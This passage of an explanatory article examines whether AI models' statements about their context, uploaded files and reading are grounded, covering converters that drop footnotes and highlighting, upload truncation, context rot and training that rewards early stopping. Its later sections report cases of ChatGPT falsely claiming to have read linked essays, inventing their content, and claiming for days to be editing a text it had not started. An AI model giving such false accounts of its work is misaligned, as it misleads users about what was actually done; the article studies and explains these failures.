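|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |

The remarks became much rarer, but accuracy barely rose. With about 30 puzzles at each size, the trained model solved two more with 5 disks and one more with 7, so most of the 7-disk failures did not happen because a capable model gave up too soon. The control's poor score at 5 disks is more striking, and suggests that reasoning that dwells on length is a bad example to learn from. On the smallest grids, a task absent from training, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30%. The control reached 23.3%, so most of that gain came from learning correct reasoning of any kind.

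The trained model became more persistent, writing up to 38,000 tokens even in failed attempts. But the researchers report no token estimates for it, so it may have learned to keep going without getting better at judging how much space it needed.

### Agents that can see how much they have used

If ignorance of *U* were the main cause, showing models their usage should cure the problem. An NVIDIA study tested agents that had this information. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, compared two ways of handling compaction:

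- In *harness-driven* compaction, the harness acts when usage reaches 80% of the budget. It replaces the earlier history with a summary, but keeps the initial instructions and the 10 most recent events.
- In *model-driven* compaction, the model decides when to compact, picks a range of events and writes a summary to replace them. An archive keeps the originals, which the model can retrieve.

In the model-driven version, the agent saw a live usage indicator and received a warning near the limit. Its instructions were to consider compacting only once usage reached 85%. The researchers tested four models on 90 questions about US federal finances, which required searching a large set of documents, and on 22 machine-learning competitions. They set context budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

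Controlling their own compaction helped some models when space was tight. With a 32,000-token budget, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the finance questions rose from 21% to 56%. The researchers then removed the instruction about timing and looked at how full the context was when each model first compacted.

| Model | Budget (tokens) | Median usage at first compaction, with instruction | Without instruction |
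|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | almost never compacted | 16% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was less sensitive to the change. Without the instruction, Opus 5.5 typically began compacting after about 20,000 tokens, with more than 100,000 still free. Ignorance of usage alone can't explain this, because the indicator showed the number of tokens used throughout. The models may have overestimated how many tokens the rest of the task would need, or they may have valued a short context for its own sake.

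Early compaction can be a sensible choice. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that context rot gives an agent reason to compact before the window is full. With a 32,000-token budget, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own context, and it scored slightly higher (43% against 41%). Space can also run out suddenly. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), 102 of the 200 sessions without compaction ended because the reasoning in a single turn used up the rest of the window. The median prompt at the last successful turn was 17,800 tokens, in a window of 49,000. Compacting when the window was a third full would have been cautious, but not unreasonable.

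The scores better indicate whether compacting early was a mistake. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the timing instruction than under harness-driven compaction. That is about seven questions on a 90-question test, and Devoto and colleagues warn that small differences may not be significant. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change, so Opus 5.5 compacted earliest without measurably lowering its score.

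Opus 5.5 also did something closer to what Cognition had seen. With a 64,000-token budget, it usually responded to the first warning by giving its final answer, although it could have compacted its context and continued. The other models mostly compacted. The warning was accurate, and Opus 5.5's mistake, if it was one, was treating a nearly full context as the end of the task.

Showing a model a countdown of its remaining tokens can make its statements about the space left more accurate but its decisions worse. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model occasionally trims its work or suggests starting a new session when a session runs very long, most often if the harness displays such a countdown. Anthropic advises developers to avoid displaying these counts where possible.

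### Training that rewards short runs

Devoto and colleagues suggest that some models compact early because their developers trained them to keep their work short. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt at a task, and training makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Long attempts are expensive, so developers often penalize them. Kimi K3's developers gave a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeded its token budget.

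Such a penalty can make giving up the better choice. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Partway through a hard problem, a model has a 30% chance of solving it within the budget, a 50% chance of exceeding the budget and a 20% chance of finishing with a wrong answer. If it continues, its average reward is

0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.2

If the model stops and submits a wrong answer, it earns 0. Training would therefore favour stopping, even though the model would solve the problem almost a third of the time if it continued. Without the penalty, continuing would earn 0.3 on average.

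*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies this incentive in a system that controls how long another model reasons. It proposes penalizing wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused, as well as answers that exceed it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that rises in proportion to length, and an attempt that exhausts its budget receives no reward for correctness. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek trained a relative of the model in NVIDIA's study with a per-token penalty that is larger at lower effort settings.

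A model with this kind of training could stop early without any false estimate of *L*, *U* or *N*. It might give lack of space as its reason because that is a common reason for stopping, without having compared the space left with the work remaining. This would explain early compaction by agents with an accurate usage indicator. However, Devoto and colleagues haven't tested the idea and don't know how most of the models were trained.

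Sonnet 4.5 stopped rushing when Cognition switched on the larger window, so the apparent limit mattered in that case. A general preference for short work doesn't fully explain this, because it would have made the model rush after about the same number of tokens whatever the window's size. Most likely, training inclined the model to finish early near a limit, and its estimate of the limit determined when it did so.

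Prompts can change the behaviour whatever its cause, but they can also make the model's self-reports less reliable. For harnesses that must display a token count, Anthropic suggests adding a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining." A harness that includes that sentence in every request will still send it when the window is almost full. A user who then asks whether the rest of the report will fit may get a confident yes based on the reassurance rather than the token count.

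## Footnotes, highlighting and layout in uploaded documents

A document that fits easily in the context window can still reach the model incomplete. The software that converts the file may drop footnotes, colours and tracked changes, or separate a note from the sentence it refers to. The model may then misreport the document even if it summarizes its input correctly.

Suppose that page 62 of the user's 120-page report contains the sentence "The new scheme cut waiting times by 12%", followed by a raised 14. Footnote 14, at the bottom of the page, reads "After a correction to the data, waiting times rose by 3%." Anyone who misses the note will wrongly conclude that waiting times fell.

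### One footnote in five forms

What the model receives in place of that page depends on the file format and the converter.

| Starting point | What the model may receive |
|---|---|
| Word file, main text only | "The new scheme cut waiting times by 12%." |
| Word file, converted with linked notes | The sentence with a marker for note 14, and the note under the same marker at the end of the document |
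| Text of a PDF | "The ministry plans to extend it to 14 After a correction to the data, waiting times rose by 3%. every region by 2028." |
| Web page | The sentence with a 14 in brackets, and the note in a list at the end of the page |
| Image of the page | The page as printed, with the raised 14 and the note at the bottom |

A Word file is a compressed package that stores the main text and the footnotes in separate parts. Where the reader sees a raised footnote number, the main text contains only a code that points to the note, and Word works out the number when it displays the page. A converter that reads only the main part therefore outputs the sentence with no sign of a note.

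Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, tested plain text extraction and three open-source converters (Docling, Unstructured and docx2python) on Word files, using a set of questions written by Microsoft. Eight of the questions concerned footnotes, and a model scored zero on them with all four methods.

Other converters do keep notes. *Convert Word documents from docx to simple and clean HTML and Markdown* lists footnotes and endnotes among Mammoth's features. hsiangjenli's blog post *MarkItDown* names Mammoth as a component of MarkItDown, Microsoft's tool for preparing files for language models, so MarkItDown should also keep notes in Word files. Microsoft describes MarkItDown as a tool for text analysis, not for making faithful copies for human readers.

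MarkItDown and Docling both produce Markdown, a plain-text format that uses symbols for headings, links and other structure. Some versions of Markdown have a notation for footnotes, including the version used by Pandoc, a converter that reads Word files (MacFarlane, 2025, *Pandoc User's Guide*). In Pandoc's notation, the same marker appears after the sentence and before the note, so a model can match the two even if they are 50 pages apart.

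When Docling kept footnotes, its Markdown output in March 2026 had no notation to mark them. The Docling feature request *Improved Footnote Serialization in MarkdownDocSerializer* (2026) shows notes exported as lines beginning with a bare number. It proposes a footnote notation so that language models won't mistake the notes for a numbered list.

Some importers keep every note but renumber the notes or deliver them separately. CKEditor's *Footnotes* describes a web-based editor's Word importer, which merges footnotes and endnotes into one list in the order their markers appear. Footnote 14 would get a higher number if an endnote came before it. According to Tiptap's *Footnotes and endnotes*, another importer extracts the notes but supplies them only to programs that call its web service directly. Tiptap's own editor extension calls the same service but leaves the notes out.

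A PDF usually stores characters with their positions on the page, and often nothing identifies a line of small print as a footnote. Software that extracts the text has to work out the reading order. If it goes from top to bottom, the notes come between the last line of one page and the first line of the next, interrupting any sentence that runs across the break. A footnote's marker may also run into the text as "12%.14", which looks like a misprinted number. Duan (2025), in *Accelerating End-to-End PDF to Markdown Conversion through Assisted Generation*, reports that PyMuPDF, a tool for extracting PDF text, generally keeps the right order except around elements such as footnotes and captions.

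Web pages often collect their notes at the end. A test page from the University of Virginia Library has a bracketed number after a sentence and the same number in front of the note below. The matching numbers work well if the model receives the whole page. If the software passes on only the paragraphs that match a search, the model may not receive the note.

An image of the page preserves the most because it keeps the raised number and the note in their original positions. But the number is small, and Tungsten Automation, which makes text-recognition software, warns that recognizing superscript note numbers takes good resolution and image quality. Its software doesn't support footnotes that continue onto another page. Vision models work differently, but a blurred 14 may be just as hard for them to tell from an 11.

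AI companies document which of these forms their products use, but not always what happens to the notes. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude app extracts only text from Word files and other non-PDF documents. The page does not cover footnotes. Google says Gemini processes PDFs visually but receives other documents as plain text, without charts or formatting.

A user who needs the footnotes in a Word file can therefore save the file as a PDF before uploading, which keeps each note on its page. This would help less with the 120-page report in the Claude app, where the model doesn't receive page images for PDFs that long.

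### Colour and highlighting

Authors also use formatting to convey meaning. A policy document may contain 50 requirements, with the three most urgent in red. If the converter drops the colour, the model receives all 50 requirements without the marking that sets those three apart.

Zhao and colleagues scanned more than 6,000 Word policy documents and found red text or highlighting in 32.8% of them. In 10.3%, the marking was on a sentence stating an obligation. Another 2.6% had such marking only outside the main text, such as in headers, footnotes or comments.

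They then built a test from documents whose authors had marked at least one requirement and left at least three unmarked. Claude Opus 4.6 received one converted document at a time and had to list every requirement the author had singled out for special attention. A program compared each list with the formatting codes in the original file, so no person or model judged the answers. The main comparison covered 76 documents.

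The score, F1, combines *precision* (*P*), the share of listed requirements that the author had really marked, with *recall* (*R*), the share of marked requirements that the model listed:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect list scores 1. The researchers report F1 and precision (*P*) for each converter, so recall (*R*) can be calculated as *R* = F1 × *P* / (2*P* − F1).

| Conversion | F1 | Precision | Recall (calculated) | False-positive rate |
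|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The researchers' parser | 0.690 | 0.824 | 0.59 | 0.011 |
| docx2python | 0.586 | 0.797 | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| Docling | 0.150 | 0.196 | 0.12 | 0.043 |
| Plain text | 0.075 | 0.437 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

The model found more than half of the marked requirements when the formatting was intact, but only about one in 25 in plain text. The free converter docx2python, which also keeps character formatting, made up most of the difference, so an operator could avoid much of the loss without building new software. But the researchers' version took roughly twice as many tokens as plain text, which matters when a report already barely fits in the context window.

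The false-positive rate is the share of *unmarked* requirements that the model listed anyway. It was about four times as high with Docling as with the researchers' parser. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model guesses when it can't see the marks. The plain-text result fits this explanation poorly, because the model had no formatting to use and yet had the lowest false-positive rate of the four. Docling keeps some font formatting, so the model may have mistaken bold type for the author's marks, but the researchers didn't test this.

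The wording of the requirements gave little indication of which ones were marked, so even a careful reader of the plain text could have identified few of them. The researchers trained a classifier to pick out the marked requirements from their text alone, and it scored 0.664 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple rule that looked for urgent words scored 0.508.

The researchers removed one kind of formatting at a time. Removing highlighting lowered the average F1 per document by 0.302, and removing colour lowered it by 0.262. Removing bold, italics, strikethrough or typewriter-style fonts changed it by no more than 0.003. The researchers argue that bold is too common to single anything out, since one document alone contained over a thousand bold markers.

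But this result follows largely from the test's design. The researchers counted a requirement as marked only if it was red or highlighted, so bold type could help the model only where it coincided with those marks. If a document uses bold for the important rules, losing the bold could do just as much harm.

Preserving the formatting didn't guarantee a good answer. When the researchers repeated the test with five other models, none of the six scored above 0.075 with plain text. Even with the researchers' parser, Claude Sonnet 5 reached only 0.164. Nearly everything it listed was correct, but it listed very little. Some models also did better when the colour was explained. When the converted text labelled a red passage as a critical warning, instead of giving only its colour code, Claude Opus 4.6's average F1 rose by 0.085, which was barely statistically significant.

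Plain text extraction from PDFs loses formatting in a similar way, because a highlight in a PDF is only a coloured rectangle behind the letters. On a benchmark with 126 formatted passages, it recovered the words of 107 but none of the formatting.

### How a parser lost its footnotes unnoticed

Zhao and colleagues designed their parser to keep content that other converters lose, but it still dropped footnotes. They found this out when they ran it on the Office Comprehension Benchmark, the Microsoft set mentioned above, which has 326 questions about 59 Word documents. The parser scored zero on the questions about footnotes, document properties, headers and footers because it read only the main part of each file.

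After the parser's developers added the missing parts, its overall score rose from 0.853 to 0.959, and its footnote score rose from 0 to 1. They made the repairs after seeing where the parser failed on this benchmark, and only eight questions concern footnotes, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other documents. The earlier zero matters more for self-reports, because the developers didn't know that the parser was dropping footnotes, and none of the converters in their tests reported missing content. A model that receives the converted text has even less evidence that anything is missing.

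The parser had also dropped tracked changes, Word's record of a reviewer's edits. If a reviewer changes "Reply within 30 days" to "Reply within 10 days," Word stores the deleted "30" and the inserted "10" in special wrappers. A converter that looks only for ordinary text skips both, so the model receives "Reply within days."

In that case the gap is at least visible. It is worse when only the old number survives. In the 28 tracked revisions the researchers examined, plain text extraction lost the value entirely in 16 and kept only the outdated one in 3. A model that received the outdated deadline would state it with nothing in its input to contradict it.

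A converter's output can also depend on its settings. In a test in Pandoc's code, the converter keeps reviewers' comments, with names and dates, when it runs with an option to include all tracked changes. Two chatbots built on the same model and converter could therefore receive different versions of the same file.

### Notes that arrive in the wrong place

A converter can keep the text of a footnote but lose its connection to the sentence that cites it. Duan had two vision models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, convert images of research paper pages into Markdown. Both put footnotes at the end of the document instead of where the text cited them.

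Duan counts this as an error but doesn't report how often it happened. Both models date from 2024. Moving a note is harmless if its marker survives, since many books print their notes at the end. Without the marker, nothing in the model's input links the 12% cut to the note that corrects it.

Zhu, Colavizza and Romanello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing*, measured how well models find references in footnotes. They converted research papers to text and had each model list every work that a paper cited. Among the German papers, 219 had their references in a bibliography at the end, 20 only in footnotes, and 12 in both. The table gives the F1 scores.

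| Model | Bibliography only | Footnotes only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

All four models did much worse with footnotes, but the study doesn't isolate the cause. The converter may have lost or scattered some notes before the models saw them. German scholars also abbreviate repeated references as "Ebd.", the equivalent of "ibid." The answer key included these abbreviations as references, so a model that left them out would lose points even if it had received and understood every note. The footnote scores come from only a few papers, and newer models may do better.

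Search systems can also separate a note from its sentence. They typically split a long document into pieces and retrieve the ones that best match the question. If the user asks how much the scheme cut waiting times, the search may return the piece with the 12% figure and miss the one with the note that corrects it.

Kulkarni, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain*, tried to prevent this in tax documents, where footnotes often contain definitions and exceptions. Their system stores the footnotes from each page as a separate piece, with links to the sections on that page. When a search finds the footnotes, the system also retrieves those sections and adds the footnotes to them under a label.

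This connects a note to a section, not to an exact sentence. As the researchers describe it, the process also starts from the note, so a search that finds only the sentence may still miss the note. On 546 questions, the best version of the system included 68.0% of the facts in the reference answers, compared with 66.6% without the special handling of sections and footnotes. The researchers don't report how much of this difference came from footnotes, or how many of the questions needed one.

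### Received, linked and used

The answer "Yes, I read footnotes" combines three claims:

- *Received*: the text of the note reached the model.
- *Linked*: the model can tell which sentence the note belongs to.
- *Used*: the note affected the model's answer.

If the user asks before uploading anything, the model can only describe how files are usually handled, because it normally has no information about the converter. An answer of "yes" could be true for a Word file converted with MarkItDown but false for the same file converted with the version of Docling that Zhao and colleagues tested.

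A model can show that it received a footnote by quoting it. If it sees no footnotes, it can't tell whether the document had none or they were lost, unless a marker with no matching note shows that something is missing. It can accurately report that it sees no footnotes in the text it received, but telling the user that the document has none goes beyond its evidence.

The model can check which sentence a footnote belongs to when the two have matching markers. If the note is only a line that starts with 14, the model has to infer the sentence from the note's subject. That is easy for a note about waiting times, but much harder for one that reads "Excluding 2024." The model can also match the wrong note if the numbering restarts in every chapter, because a long report may then have a dozen notes with the same number.

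It is harder for the model to check whether it *used* the note. If its summary gives a 3% rise, and that figure appears only in the note, the note must have contributed. If the summary mentions neither figure, the model may have overlooked the note, or it may have taken the note into account and left the topic out. The model can reread its summary and offer a plausible explanation, but the note and the summary look the same in both cases.

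A tester can find out whether a footnote affects a model's summary by editing the footnote. Suppose the summary gives a 3% rise with the original footnote, an 8% rise after the tester changes the number to 8, and a 12% cut after the tester deletes the footnote. The footnote clearly affects the summary, whatever the model reports about it. The same method shows whether a self-report is grounded.

Checking whether a model received a footnote, or whether the note is still linked to the text, requires no privileged access, so developers who run their own converter can search its output for the note instead of asking the model.

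Converting a document can preserve highlighted text but lose the highlighting. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a model to reorganize 68 documents into reference files and then asked which requirements the authors had marked. The reference files contained the text of 61% to 67% of the marked requirements, depending on the converter, but F1 for identifying them as marked was 0.503 with the researchers' parser and 0.084 with Docling. A model working from the Docling version could truthfully report that it had read many of the highlighted sentences without knowing which ones they were.

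### A test with planted facts

Zhao and colleagues scored lists of requirements, and Zhu and colleagues scored lists of references. Neither team asked the models whether they could see the footnotes, so their results don't show how often such a claim is true. A user can test it in a particular product with a few short files:

1. Write a page of text with several similar sentences and attach a footnote to one of them. Put an invented fact in the note, such as "The Ostrel collection contains 4,317 brass buttons."
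2. Make a version in each format of interest, such as Word, PDF, a saved web page and a scan. Use a different name and number in each, so that the answer for one file is wrong for the others.
3. Make two control copies of each file, one with no footnote and one with the invented fact in the main text.
4. Upload each file in a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats turned off, and ask "Can you see any footnotes in this file?"
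5. Ask for the fact, for example "How many brass buttons does the Ostrel collection contain?" If the answer is right, ask which sentence the note belongs to.
6. Repeat the test several times for each file, because the answers may vary.

The answers to the first two questions can combine in four ways.

| "Can you see any footnotes?" | Planted fact | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | The note arrived, and the model recognized it as a footnote |
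| Yes | Wrong or missing | The note did not arrive, and the model described usual practice |
| No | Correct | The text arrived without anything to identify it as a footnote |
| No | Wrong or missing | The note did not arrive |

The controls help rule out other explanations. If the model also reports footnotes in the copy that has none, its "yes" is weak evidence that it received them in the other copy. If it also can't find the fact when it's in the main text, the problem isn't specific to footnotes.

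A simple measure of whether the claim is grounded is the difference

*D* = (share of "yes" answers when the note arrived) − (share of "yes" answers when it did not)

Suppose the model gives the planted fact in all 10 conversations with the PDF and in none of the 10 with the Word file. If it reported seeing footnotes in all 20, it would be right half the time, but *D* would be 1 − 1 = 0 because its answer didn't depend on what it received. If it reported seeing them in 9 of the PDF conversations and 2 of the Word conversations, *D* would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

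The order of the questions can affect the result, because a model that has just denied seeing footnotes may stick to that answer when asked for a fact from one. Asking for the fact first in some conversations helps to check for this. A model with a tool for running programs might also open the Word file and read the footnotes directly. The tester should note when this happens, because the answer then reflects what the tool found rather than what the converter passed on.

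A correct answer about a footnote in a PDF doesn't show whether the model received the footnote as text or in the page image. A scan without a text layer tests the image alone, provided the product doesn't run text recognition first. In the Claude app, padding the PDF to more than 100 pages tests the text alone.

A tester can check whether the model uses a footnote by adding one that reverses the meaning of the sentence it is attached to, like the correction to the waiting times, and asking for a summary without mentioning footnotes. If the summary leaves out the correction but the model can quote it when asked, the model received the footnote but didn't use it.

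The same approach works for highlighting. The tester writes eight similar sentences, highlights one, and asks the model which one is highlighted. A model that receives only the words has a 1 in 8 chance of guessing right. If the tester makes three copies of the document and picks the highlighted sentence at random in each, a guessing model has a 1 in 512 chance of getting all three right.

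## Whether it has read the whole document

A chat service can accept a file and give the model only part of it. Even if the service converts the file without errors, it may put half the text in the context window and the other half in a search index. The user sees one attached file either way. The model often has no information about how the service divided the text, so its answer "Yes, I read the whole report" may be false.

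### How a service divides a file

In June 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise put up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly into the context, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. If a single document was longer, the model received the first 110,000 tokens and could reach the rest only by searching an index.

The user's 120-page report would lose a large part of its text this way. The included text would end on page 74 at 1,500 tokens per page, and on page 37 at 3,000. The footnote on page 62 that corrects the waiting times would therefore be in the context only at the lower rate. OpenAI's rule of thumb would mislead the user, because it implies that the report would fit almost three times over. Its tests suggest that about 350 pages of mixed text and images fill the allowance, which is only 314 tokens per page.

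With several files, the service first divided 55,000 tokens equally among them, then divided another 55,000 in proportion to the text left in each. For files of 20,000, 60,000 and 120,000 tokens, the equal share is 55,000 / 3, or about 18,333 tokens per file, which leaves 145,000 tokens across the three. The second step adds 55,000 / 145,000, or about 38%, of what is left in each.

| File length | Equal share | Left over | Proportional share | In the context | Part of the file |
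|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | 18,333 | 1,667 | 632 | 18,965 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 18,333 | 41,667 | 15,805 | 34,138 | 57% |
| 120,000 | 18,333 | 101,667 | 38,563 | 56,896 | 47% |

The model receives less than half of the longest file. If the user had uploaded that file alone, the model would have received 92% of it, so the two shorter documents displaced about 53,000 of its tokens. Even the shortest file loses about 1,000 tokens, although it would easily fit by itself. OpenAI specifies that the included text starts at the beginning of a single document, but doesn't say whether this holds for several. If it does, every file loses its end, where authors usually put endnotes and appendices.

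The numbers may have changed since. OpenAI's guide warns that they can change without notice, and it assumes a window of 128,000 tokens, while AI Toolbox listed 256,000 for Enterprise reasoning models in September. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* allows text files of up to 2 million tokens but doesn't state how much of a file the model receives directly. If the allowance were still 110,000 tokens, the context would contain 5.5% of a maximum-length file.

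Search makes up for some of the loss. The model writes a search phrase based on the user's question, and the index returns passages that match its words or meaning. In the June guide, OpenAI's GPT-series models ran one search per prompt, and its o-series reasoning models usually ran two or three. Search suits a question such as "What is the policy on early retirement?" OpenAI says it works less well for summarizing very large documents or comparing several. A good summary includes important points that the user didn't know to ask about, and no single search phrase will find them all.

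A search also can't establish that something is absent from a document. A sample instruction in the guide tells the model to reply "No information found" if it can't find the answer in the document. A model that has 47% of a file in its context and has run one search can follow that instruction and still mislead the user. Its reply covers only the passages it received, but the user will probably take it to cover the whole file.

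Other software may discard text without keeping an index, and may keep the end instead of the beginning. Willison (2025), in *18 posts tagged "long-context"*, describes running a Qwen2.5 model with a nominal million-token window in Ollama, a program for using open models on one's own computer. Willison asked for a detailed description of about 63,000 tokens of code, but the answer seemed to cover only the last file. The usage report listed 2,048 input tokens, about 3% of what Willison had sent, because that was Ollama's default limit regardless of the model's capacity.

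To report a cut like this, the model needs a note from the software. For the longest of the three files, the note could read "Tokens 1 to 56,896 of 120,000 included; the rest available through search." The model could then answer the user's question from the note, just as Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads its token budget. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention any such note. Without one, the model has to rely on clues, such as a last sentence that breaks off or a table of contents listing chapters that never appear. If the cut falls at the end of a chapter and the file has no table of contents, there may be no clue.

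### False claims to have read something

When a user supplies a link instead of a file, the model may receive none of the text. In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Guinzburg (2025) published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to link in a letter to an agent. According to a blogger who reposted the piece, ChatGPT quoted lines that Guinzburg hadn't written and claimed to have opened links that didn't work. In *LLMs*, a June 2025 commentary on the exchange, Marcus argues that the model probably never read the linked pages.

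*When The Oracle Lies* describes another writer's attempt at the same thing with GPT-4o. The writer sent a link to an essay called "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" and asked for an analysis. ChatGPT said it had "pulled the article," then discussed the essay's treatment of a 1984 television film of the same name. The essay doesn't mention the film. When the writer objected, ChatGPT apologized, said it had now read the real piece, and described it as a reflection on the death of the writer's brother, though the writer has never had a brother. ChatGPT produced a recognizable summary only after the writer pasted the whole essay into the chat.

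ChatGPT presented all three analyses as based on the essay, but it had the text for only one of them. The writer couldn't tell the real analysis from the invented ones by ChatGPT's assurances, only by comparing them with the essay.

When the writer asked whether ChatGPT had read the piece or guessed from the title and their earlier conversations, ChatGPT apologized and said it had made an assumption based solely on the title. That explanation was already in the question, so the model could repeat it without any record of what had happened. It may also be incomplete, because the first analysis carried source labels for Wikipedia and YouTube, which suggests that the model had used pages about the film from a web search. The writer blames an intermediate page that hid the essay from anyone following the link.

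A model generates a confession like this the same way it generated its first claim, but from a context that now also contains an accusation. An apology is a likely continuation of an accusation, whether or not the accusation is correct. Users often take the confession as the truth. Among people, an admission of fault is more believable than a boast because the person admitting it usually has something to lose. In Guinzburg's exchange, the model called itself careless and dishonest. Marcus rejects that description too, because the model was still only producing words that fitted the context.

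How much a confession is worth depends on how often the model would confess if it *had* read the text:

odds after the confession = odds before × *P*(confession | not read) / *P*(confession | read)

Suppose a user accuses a model of not having read a report, and thinks it equally likely that the model did or didn't read it. If the model confesses to such accusations 90% of the time when it hasn't read the text and 60% of the time when it has, a confession raises the chance that it didn't read the report from 50% to 60%. If it confesses equally often in both cases, a confession doesn't change that chance. A tester can estimate how often the model confesses falsely by giving it a short text, checking that it can quote any part of it, and then insisting that it didn't read the text.

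A model's admission that it hasn't done the work can also be true without being evidence. In *Is Your New Proofreader Out To Destroy Humankind?*, a writer recounts giving ChatGPT a long text to edit. For three days, whenever the writer asked about it, ChatGPT said it needed another hour or two. When asked whether it was being honest, it admitted that it hadn't started, then finished the job in under five minutes. The admission was almost certainly true, because an ordinary chat model generates text only when it answers a message. Someone who knew this could have concluded on the first day that no editing was under way, without relying on the model's admission.

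These are single conversations that people published because they went badly, so they don't show how often models make such claims. Marcus expected models that could open links to do better. Those models also leave a better record, because a failed attempt to open a page usually puts an error message in the model's context. The model can then base its report that the page didn't load on that message. In many products the user can inspect the same record, which is better evidence than anything the model says about it.

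### Text that is in the window but poorly used

Even if the whole report reaches the model, context rot may lead it to overlook parts. Willison traces the term to a June 2025 comment on the forum Hacker News. The commenter put the onset at about 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5. A month later, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on tasks that stayed equally hard while the input grew. The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* points out that Chroma sells a database for retrieving passages, so it benefits if long contexts work badly. But Chroma published its code, so others can check the results.

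Several of Chroma's experiments extended a standard test called "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Models do well on the standard test because the question and the hidden sentence usually share words. Chroma wrote eight hidden sentences for each question, some worded much like the question and others less so. In short inputs, the better models found even the sentences worded less like the question. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the wording was less similar.

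Accuracy dropped when the text also contained near misses, such as the best advice from a college *professor* or the *worst* advice from the classmate, and it dropped further with four such sentences than with one. A long report contains many near misses, such as last year's figure for the same scheme or the same figure for another region.

Chroma also used 306 questions about a user's past chats. Each model answered each question twice, once with the full history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, averaging about 300. Every model did better with the short version. The long version also requires the model to find the relevant passages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. But a person who uploads a long report needs the model to handle the length and find the relevant passages.

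Some of the errors were false self-reports. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Both dates were in the chat history, but Claude Sonnet 4 replied that they weren't. A user who got this answer about an uploaded report might conclude that the service had truncated the file, when the model had received the passage and missed it. Claude models tended to fail by declining to answer. In the tests with near misses, GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, which looks as if the model had read the text successfully.

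In the simplest experiment, models had to copy a text of 25 to 10,000 words, all identical except one, such as a single "apples" in a long run of "apple". A short program could do this perfectly at any length. The models got worse as the text grew, and they were most likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came near the beginning. Position made no notable difference in the hidden-sentence test, so no general rule such as "the middle gets lost" fits both results.

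Chroma doesn't explain what causes the decline. All 18 models it tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may maintain their performance on longer inputs. But a model can clearly receive a passage and fail to use it even when the passage isn't a footnote.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

To answer "Did you get all of it?", a model has to detect whether anything is missing from its context. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier version of this task. Models received a complete text, followed by a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed software changes from GitHub. The 4,302 tasks had an average input of only 5,000 tokens. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some of the models.

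| Model | Average | Poems | Code changes | Numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 30.9 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 40.0 | 96.0 |
| o3-mini | 60.7 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 39.4 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 23.1 | 29.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 21.9 |

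A model that listed every line of the poem would find all the missing ones with a precision of 0.1, for an F1 score of 0.18. Mixtral scored much lower on poems, although it finds hidden sentences perfectly in texts of the same length.

Added lines were far easier to spot than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter at the same rate, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. Harry Potter lines stand out in a poem, which explains some of the gap. But the gap is still very large, given that a simple program could solve both tasks in much the same way.

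Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier text. For each token it processes, the model compares that token with earlier ones and takes information from those that match. One good match is enough to find a sentence about tomato saplings. But a deleted line has no tokens in the copy to match, so the model has to search the copy for each line of the original and note which are missing. For a 500-line poem, that means 500 searches to find about 50 deleted lines.

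They tested the idea by putting the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose considerably:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning) went from 66.9 to 83.3.
- Llama 4 Maverick went from 40.2 to 62.1.
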